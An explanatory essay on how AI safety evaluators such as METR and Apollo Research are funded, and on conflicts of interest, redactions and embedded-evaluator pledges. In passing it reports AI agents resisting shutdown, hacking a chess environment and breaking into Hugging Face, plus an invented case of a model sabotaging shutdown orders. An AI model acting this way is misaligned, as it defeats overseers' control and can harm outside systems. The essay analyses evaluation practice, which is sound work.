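# Funding sources and advocacy ties of AI safety evaluation organizations

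## AI evaluators, their donors and conflicts of interest

AI safety evaluators are outside organizations that test AI companies' models or review the companies' claims about safety. They focus mostly on the frontier AI companies, the few that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluator might measure how well a model can hack into a computer system, or check whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Governments, journalists and campaigners rely on the results but can rarely repeat the tests themselves. Many evaluators depend on donations, some take payment from the companies whose models they test, and several hold strong views about how dangerous AI is, so readers have some reason to ask how far to trust a finding.

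One widely used test is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR gives AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, a set of mostly software problems, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 that was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. AI companies also use these figures. OpenAI included METR's time horizon among the outside assessments it arranged to supplement its own safety testing of GPT-5, released in 2025.

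More broadly, METR studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to its *About* page, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Palisade Research runs experiments on risky AI behavior and takes the results to policymakers. In 2025 it showed some AI agents resisting shutdown and some cheating at chess by hacking the game's environment. Epoch AI gathers data on AI progress and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI. Transluce studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so. According to its *Governance* page, it also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of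 evaluators. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets out the conditions an evaluation must meet to count as independent.

| Organization | Legal form | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations from foundations and individuals; no money from AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | Includes paid work for AI companies; no breakdown on its About page |
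| Palisade Research | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Donations, with matching grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Grants, most of the money from Coefficient Giving |
| Transluce | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Solicits donations; no payment from OpenAI for its 2026 pilot there |

A 501(c)(3) is a tax-exempt charity under US law. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

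Two of the donors in the table are also important well beyond it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grants mainly with the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, supports work on risks to humanity's survival. An evaluator can depend heavily on one such donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which covers donations of $70,000 or more, lists grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 that total about $47.8 million, almost half of it from a single grant in October 2026. All the other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million. These figures exclude Epoch's contract work, some of it for AI companies. METR's donors are more varied, and it also receives in-kind support from AI companies in the form of free tokens, the units of text in which they measure and sell the use of their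 models.

Much of the money in AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to an ecosystem that grew with this funding, and that the same people repeatedly appear on their boards.

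The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test models with public money. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both, under their earlier names, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model. Public funding means an institute doesn't depend on private donors, but it still needs companies to hand over models before release, and it works for a government that may have its own plans for the AI industry. The UK institute also helps fund METR, so government and private evaluators are not entirely separate.

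### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for research on their own products. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished between a professional's primary and secondary interests. The primary interest is what the professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as money. Thompson defined a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*).

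In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine revised Thompson's definition, replacing a tendency with a risk. The committee's version, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment or actions where a primary interest is at stake. The change is useful because someone could read Thompson's wording as requiring evidence that judgment is actually affected. Under the committee's definition, a conflict exists whether or not it has swayed anyone, so pointing it out is not an accusation.

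Under this scheme, an evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of what a model does or how well a company controls it. Its secondary interests include next year's budget, continued access to models and the careers of its staff. Most of these are legitimate, as the committee says of secondary interests in general, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary one. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, though the committee does not claim that money corrupts more. The committee also cites research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions and that people may not notice the influence on themselves.

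A conflict of interest is different from bias, error or dishonesty, although people often treat one as proof of another. If a software fault crashes half of an evaluator's test runs and the model's score comes out too low, that is an error. If the evaluator tends to rerun crashed tests only when the score looks surprisingly low, its results will be biased upward, and the staff may never notice. If they notice and say nothing, they are being dishonest. All of this could happen at an evaluator with no ties to anyone, and an evaluator with many ties could still report the right score.

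The National Academies committee argues that checking a finding is no substitute for considering ties, because the people who depend on a professional judgment usually cannot check it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. This applies with some force to AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to unreleased models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. Companies often hold a similar redaction right, which lets them remove confidential information from an evaluator's report before publication. Outside readers cannot rerun such an assessment, so they have to decide how much to trust the people who did it.

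### The company, the donor and the cause

An evaluator's secondary interests come from three sources. The company being tested may pay fees, supply tokens, offer jobs to staff, and decide whether to invite the evaluator back. The donor decides on the next grant. The third source is the evaluator's own cause, the outcome its founders and staff want to bring about. They may pursue it through advocacy, which is work intended to persuade the public or policymakers to adopt a view or policy.

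It is less settled whether a cause can be a secondary interest. Besides money, the National Academies committee's examples are professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends, family, students or colleagues. The US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with misconduct in publicly funded health research, also treats the pursuit of recognition as a nonfinancial conflict, one that is pervasive in academic life. Shackel (2017), in *The Role of Intellectual Beliefs and Professional Culture*, extends the idea to researchers' beliefs. An evaluator could object that it exists to prevent a catastrophe, so that goal is primary. The committee calls this a conflict of obligation, in which two primary interests clash and neither automatically takes priority. But governments and journalists use an evaluator's findings as measurements, and for that use accuracy has to come first. It therefore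 seems right to count a cause as a secondary interest wherever it could change what the evaluator reports.

Conflicts of interest can bias an evaluator's reports in opposite directions. In an invented case loosely modeled on Palisade's shutdown experiments, a tester orders a model to shut down 100 times, and the model sabotages the order in 7 of the runs. An evaluator that hopes the company will invite it back may report that the model complied 93% of the time and attribute the other 7 runs to confusing instructions. An evaluator that wants to warn the public may lead with an AI that refuses to be switched off. Both would be describing the same 100 runs without saying anything false. A donor could influence an evaluator in either direction, depending on whether the donor fears AI, owns shares in an AI company, or both.

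There is little reason to expect the opposing pressures from the company and the safety cause to cancel out, because they affect different decisions. The company has the most influence over what an evaluator can see and publish. The cause matters more when the evaluator chooses what to test, how hard to push the model toward bad behavior, and which results to publicize. An evaluator could easily choose an alarming question and then publish a softened answer.

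### The pledges of September 2026 and what OpenAI did next

For years, AI companies mostly brought in outsiders to test particular models. That changed after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and published its account in August. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing AI development because of the incident, linking to METR's account, and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He called on every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. These evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished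 models.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would also have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The essay came days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

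The pledges gave evaluators much more responsibility. If companies promise one another and the public that they will slow down, someone has to verify that they do. Amodei's plan gives that task to embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a regulator, while under a voluntary pledge the AI company chooses who comes in and on what terms. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits by AI evaluators.

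More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. They asked that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator, that evaluators have no other significant business with these companies, and that no payment depend on the findings. These conditions would allow a flat fee for the evaluation itself. OpenAI published its own principles four days later. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) noted that these principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes.

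On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors with quite different assignments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. As set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert human control over them or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
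- METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers.

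Goodfire fits the description of an outside check least well. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

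None of this amounts to employee-like access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

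The terms that Transluce published show how a company can have leverage over an evaluator without paying it a fee. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, may request redactions of non-public information, and bars publication of results about models that it uses only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest. It will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but have not finalized the details, so OpenAI may well still be deciding how much access to grant while Transluce writes up the first assessment. Bak-Coleman argues that the prospect of future access can shape what an evaluator reports now, and that AEF-1 cannot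 address this.

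## Refusing payment from AI companies

METR, which tests AI companies' models, says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", but this statement does not promise that it never will. METR also says on its donation page that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It was previously open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

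METR does accept non-cash help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Some of these companies have also let it see unreleased models, internal data and confidential versions of their safety reports.

Nearly all of METR's income comes from donations. The exception is a small contract to help the European AI Office, which oversees advanced models for the EU, assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR's first funding on an institutional scale came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include:

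- the Sijbrandij, Packard, LaCentra-Sumerlin and Astralis foundations, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Expa.org
- the UK's AI Security Institute
- pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which collect money from many people and decide where to send it
- donors whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund advised to give
- individuals, among them David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman and some people from the trading firm Jane Street

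METR's *About* page doesn't list donation amounts, so a reader can't tell from it whether one of these donors supplies a large share of the money.

METR says it relies on independent donors because they leave it free to pursue the research it finds most promising and help keep that research accurate. One project it shows to potential donors illustrates that freedom. In this randomized trial, experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and companies that sell such tools had no obvious reason to commission it.

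The policy's main drawback is that it makes hiring harder. To judge a company's argument that its model is safe, METR needs people who understand how companies train and monitor their models, and many of those people could work for the companies instead. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but it has to raise the money from donors, while the labs can draw on revenue and investment. Fundraising limits how many people METR can hire, and therefore how much it can publish, so the policy becomes more expensive whenever pay rises at the AI companies.

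### The argument for refusal

The case for refusing payment can be set out in four steps:

1. If a company pays an evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please the company.
2. METR takes no payment from AI companies.
3. METR gets nothing else from them that gives it a reason of similar strength.
4. So METR has no reason of that strength to please them.

The conclusion leaves open whether METR wants to please its donors or whether its concern about AI affects its findings. Still, it would matter a lot to readers if true, because the company has the most to lose from an unfavorable report. METR's own statements establish step 2. Step 3 is much more doubtful, because METR gets free tokens and confidential access from the companies and presumably wants to keep getting them.

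If OpenAI gives METR free tokens to test an OpenAI model, and METR uses them all in the test, METR is no richer afterwards. Free tokens for METR's own research and engineering are different, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. These tokens are worth as much to METR as cash, up to the amount it would have bought.

Suppose an evaluator with a $20 million budget uses $2 million worth of free tokens a year for its own research. If four companies each supply a quarter of them, one angry company could withdraw $500,000 worth, equal to 2.5% of the budget. The evaluator would notice the loss, but it could still buy tokens for any publicly available model. If a single company supplied all of them, the loss would equal 10% of the budget, which is enough to worry a manager. These figures are invented, and METR's *About* page doesn't state the value of its tokens. A dollar figure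 for each company would let readers judge how close this support comes to a payment.

Access is a bigger problem because METR can't get it anywhere else. Only Anthropic can show METR how its unreleased models score or let its researchers explain what the scores mean. Anthropic, however, can turn to other evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

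Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator exclude any organization that holds equity in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part. The operational part is harder for any evaluator that specializes in studying companies from the inside, because that work requires access granted by the company.

An evaluator can want continued access to AI companies for reasons other than money. METR's stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it argues that this requires visibility into AI development. Someone at METR could sincerely believe that dropping one harsh sentence is justified if it secures another year of access to a company, because next year's models will be more dangerous and the evidence about them more important. This motive may be harder to resist than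 a fee, because the person giving in would feel that they were serving the mission.

Step 3 is therefore false, or at least unproven, for work that depends on confidential access. But the policy still limits the damage to an evaluator if a company cuts it off after a damning report. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from that company would have to lay people off, while one funded by donations would lose a project but keep its staff and move on to other work.

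METR's donation page presents three achievements: the time-horizon research, the trial with programmers, and the Frontier Risk Report, which covers AI agents inside the companies. METR could continue the first two kinds of work without the companies' cooperation by using publicly available models. But the page also suggests that donors value access. If all the companies denied METR access, it would have less to show its funders, so the companies could reduce its income without ever having paid it.

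### Four companies in one report

METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 as a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report assessed the risk that AI agents working inside an AI company would intentionally cause harm there. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements.

METR says in its announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies let it test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also showed METR non-public evidence about how they keep agents under control. They had the right to approve what METR disclosed from this evidence, but they had no editorial control over the public version.

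A company that approves the evidence in a METR report can soften the report without controlling its text. It can't change "the monitoring is weak" to "the monitoring is adequate", as a company with editorial control could, but it can remove the logs that show why the monitoring is weak. METR may then publish the criticism without public evidence, or it may prefer a milder claim that it can document.

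The project also gave the companies some bargaining power before testing began. A report on the industry is less useful with each major company that stays out, so METR had a reason to offer terms that the most reluctant of the four would sign. Because this was a pilot, each company could also use the experience to decide whether to join a second round. But the companies also faced some pressure to stay in. If the public learned that one had pulled out while its three rivals stayed, that company would look as if it had something to hide.

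These terms are much better for the public than METR's earliest ones. METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR has since asked people not to describe those tests as audits.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's most detailed look inside a single company came later in 2026, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can check the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks,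 the computing power used in training, headcount and AI use.

Anthropic paid nothing for the assessment but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The work took two and a half people eleven weeks, a little over half a year of one person's time, and METR's donors funded it. Refusing payment therefore has the odd effect that donors pay for an assessment that Anthropic, one of the world's richest startups, can cite as proof of its openness.

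METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the rate is 1.9 times the old one, and a single year brings nearly two years' worth of the earlier progress. The estimate moves a good deal with the method:

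| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR considered most of the alternative analyses about equally good fits to the data. It offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

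METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Writing code 12 times as fast may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

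The benchmarks alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. Most, but not all, of the METR team settled on a figure near 2, partly because of other evidence they had seen inside Anthropic, much of which is not public.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. The assessment opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without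 revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR reports that Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help rival companies move faster. This explanation has considerable merit, because the assessment was about what speeds up AI research, so the most informative evidence was also likely to be the most useful to a competitor. Someone who worries about a race between AI companies might not want it published either. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

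Anthropic could give the same explanation for redacting evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR saw both the evidence and the redactions, so it is the only outside party that could object. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The evaluation depended heavily on that judgment, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it all together. When evidence is ambiguous, an evaluator's slight leaning can change the conclusion without anyone making a mistake that a critic could identify. The redactions also protect METR from its critics, because the missing evidence can't be checked by a skeptic who suspects that METR exaggerates the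 speed of AI progress out of fear of AI, or by one who thinks it went easy on Anthropic.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a different standard six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she accepted that outside scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie. But as far as possible, they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions rather than trust evaluators' judgment. This would also make it easier for the public to see which evaluators are competent and tough, and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

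Cotra conceded that redactions and limited staff time would always keep reports short of the ideal. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she thought came fairly close, left out the prompts and code METR had used. The Anthropic assessment fell much further short. Its evaluator believed strongly in publishing its evidence and took no money from Anthropic, but still had to leave out most of the best evidence.

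The redactions in the Anthropic assessment removed much of the reason for believing its main estimate, but other redactions do less damage. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, listed what the report had left out: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

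A company can also have more influence over an evaluator's wording than a right to redact would give it. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under what it called an "unpaid agreement". According to METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), METR wrote a first draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text, which Anthropic printed in its report on the model.

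Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. To its credit, METR disclosed all this at the top of the summary. But a reader who saw only the word "unpaid" would have little idea how much Anthropic had contributed to the evidence and the text.

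### Whether criticism has cost METR its access

METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence that it doesn't avoid criticizing the companies that give it access. It presumably would if it were afraid of losing that access.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that automated AI research posed little risk. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

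Anthropic continued to give METR access over the next five months. It shared a private version of its next risk report, let METR study its research from inside the company for eleven weeks, and gave a METR team desks and equipment in its offices. METR then criticized Anthropic again. On November 5, the same day as the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report Anthropic issued in August.

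In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a pace 1.97 times the old one. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two rather than below two.

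METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of capability or acceleration at which a company is supposed to take extra care.

This was an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's candor, and METR could make it only because Anthropic had shared the private report. It counts against the idea that access had made METR timid, but less than it first appears to, because Anthropic had little reason to resist the larger message of the two November publications. An outside estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled supported its chief executive's September case for slowing down. It also suggested to investors that the company was pulling ahead.

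The estimate also fits METR's own concerns about AI. Neither the company's interest nor METR's cause gave METR much reason to report a lower number, so reporting a high one shows little about how METR would behave under pressure. The May review is a better test because METR told Anthropic that its safety argument was poor when this criticism did not benefit Anthropic, and their relationship continued afterward.

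Anthropic's response to METR's criticism doesn't show how other companies would react. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety and has publicly promised to give evaluators access, so ending access for its best-known critic would have been embarrassing. A company with less of a reputation to protect could avoid another evaluation by saying it was too busy. Outsiders also can't see whether a criticism was softened before publication. The record with Anthropic makes it unlikely that METR routinely suppresses serious objections, but it can't rule out smaller concessions in wording or emphasis.

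### Former employees and pooled funds

Without METR's ban on donations from frontier company employees, a company could encourage its staff to fund the evaluator testing its models. The words "at the direction of" extend the ban to donations that an employee has a relative or a foundation send. But the ban is based on employment, and a donor's financial interest in a company often depends on something else.

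As worded, the ban would allow a hypothetical researcher who left Anthropic last year with $10 million in shares to give METR $300,000, because the researcher is no longer an employee. Yet if a harsh METR report lowered the value of the shares by 5%, the researcher would lose $500,000, more than the donation. The ban does stop a new receptionist at OpenAI who owns no shares from giving $50. If the aim is to keep out donors who gain from a favorable report, the ban gets both cases wrong. It also allows donations from people who own shares in AI companies but never worked at one.

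The rule looks more sensible if its aim is to keep the company itself from influencing METR. A company can promote its employees, fire them or match their donations, and METR may need to interview those same employees for its next assessment. The company has much less power over former employees. The rule is also easy to apply, since METR can ask donors where they work without asking for a list of their investments.

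The rule allows the former researcher's gift, but the gift could still be a concern, depending on how much METR relies on the money. A gift of $300,000 from one of many donors gives METR little reason to worry about the price of Anthropic shares. A gift that paid for a third of its staff would give it more reason, even if the donor never mentioned Anthropic. The ban applies the same way to gifts of any size, so METR would have to handle a case like this under its separate conflict-of-interest policy.

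Pooled funds raise a different problem, because it isn't clear who counts as the donor. Suppose a fund collects $10 million, including $2 million from people who work at frontier AI companies, and its managers give METR $1 million. Proportionally, $200,000 of that grant came from people whose direct gifts METR would have to refuse. On the most natural reading, the ban still doesn't apply, because the fund made the donation and none of those employees chose METR.

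That reading is reasonable as long as the employees have no say in where the money goes. METR may not know who they are, which would make it hard to try to please them. The risk is greater at the fund, whose managers might hesitate to support an evaluator that was causing problems for their largest donors' employers. If an employee gives on the condition that the fund passes the money to METR, the employee is directing the gift and the ban should apply. The case is harder when an employee attaches no conditions but chooses a fund because it has supported METR every year, since the result may be much the same as with a direct gift.

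METR recommends giving through every.org, a platform that combines donations and passes them on in batches. If METR doesn't learn who gave what, it depends on donors to read the warning and comply. The same is true of pooled funds, unless METR asks their managers how much of the money comes from frontier company employees and whether any of those employees asked for it to go to METR.

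## Accepting payment from AI companies

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, takes the opposite view to METR and asks companies to pay for its work. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market price. It accepts that other arrangements may become preferable once the field has matured.

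One argument for charging AI companies is that testing is skilled work that someone has to pay for. The companies create the risk and earn the revenue, so it seems fair that they should pay, as public companies pay their own financial auditors. Donors' money could then go to research that no company would buy. Fees also grow with the amount of work, so if companies release twice as many models, an evaluator that charges can hire more people without first having to persuade a foundation to give it a grant. Apollo Research (2026) gave a similar reason for becoming a for-profit company in January, saying that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that it expected to have trouble meeting that demand as a nonprofit.

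Charging a fee can also make an evaluator's access more dependable. A paying company signs a contract that can oblige it to supply a model, computing power and staff time by a certain date, whereas an unpaid evaluator relies largely on the company's goodwill. Donations are not neutral either, since many donors to AI safety have strong views about AI. An evaluator with five competing clients may be more independent than one with a single large donor.

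Supporters of payment can argue that an evaluator's reputation is its main asset, because a clean report from a firm known for leniency is worth little to the company that bought it. But concern for reputation discourages leniency only if outsiders can tell when an evaluator has been lenient, which is difficult when most of the evidence is confidential.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that auditors in other fields, such as finance, also feel pressure to please their clients, but that mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators partly offset this pressure. AI companies mostly volunteer for evaluation and negotiate each contract separately. The comparison therefore supports paying evaluators under enforced rules, but AI evaluation has few such rules so far.

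### Apollo's rules for its contracts

Under its own rules, Apollo doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. It also refuses other grants and investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.

Charging AI companies no more than the market price supports a policy of refusing their grants. If an evaluation is worth $300,000 and the company pays $1 million, the extra $700,000 is effectively a grant. But the market price is hard to establish when only a handful of organizations sell evaluations.

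The rule on outcomes covers only the current contract, so a company can pay in full for a harsh report and then hire a different evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem, and they also want auditors to avoid relying on any single client for a material share of their revenue. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Apollo's published norms contain no such limit.

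A limit of 15% would be hard to meet. An evaluator funded entirely by fees from frontier AI companies would need at least seven of them as clients. An evaluator with three such clients, each providing 15% of its revenue, would have to earn the other 55% elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also do other kinds of work.

### Selling a remedy for the risk

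Before 2026, Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses a project and receives donations on its behalf. It has since become a public benefit corporation, and it now has a separate team building products for sale.

Unlike a nonprofit, which has no owners and can't distribute profits, a public benefit corporation has shareholders who can receive dividends and sell their shares. In Delaware, for example, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This gives them legal protection if they turn down a lucrative contract that would undermine that purpose. However, the law doesn't specify how much weight they must give the purpose, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for neglecting it, so a government that relied on a poor evaluation could not.

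Apollo Research announced several safeguards. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it was taking from the nonprofit and paid the nonprofit that amount, so that investors wouldn't get donor-funded work for free. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, and none of the investors Apollo named is a frontier AI company. Donors still support Apollo's policy work and some of its research.

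Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. A second will join if the board grows to six. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting very rapid AI progress. With a third of the votes, mission directors can object to a decision but can't block it, unless they have further powers that Apollo did not announce. Their mission is to reduce extreme risks from AI rather than to ensure accuracy, so they have strong reason to oppose a report softened for a customer but less reason to oppose one that slightly exaggerates a danger.

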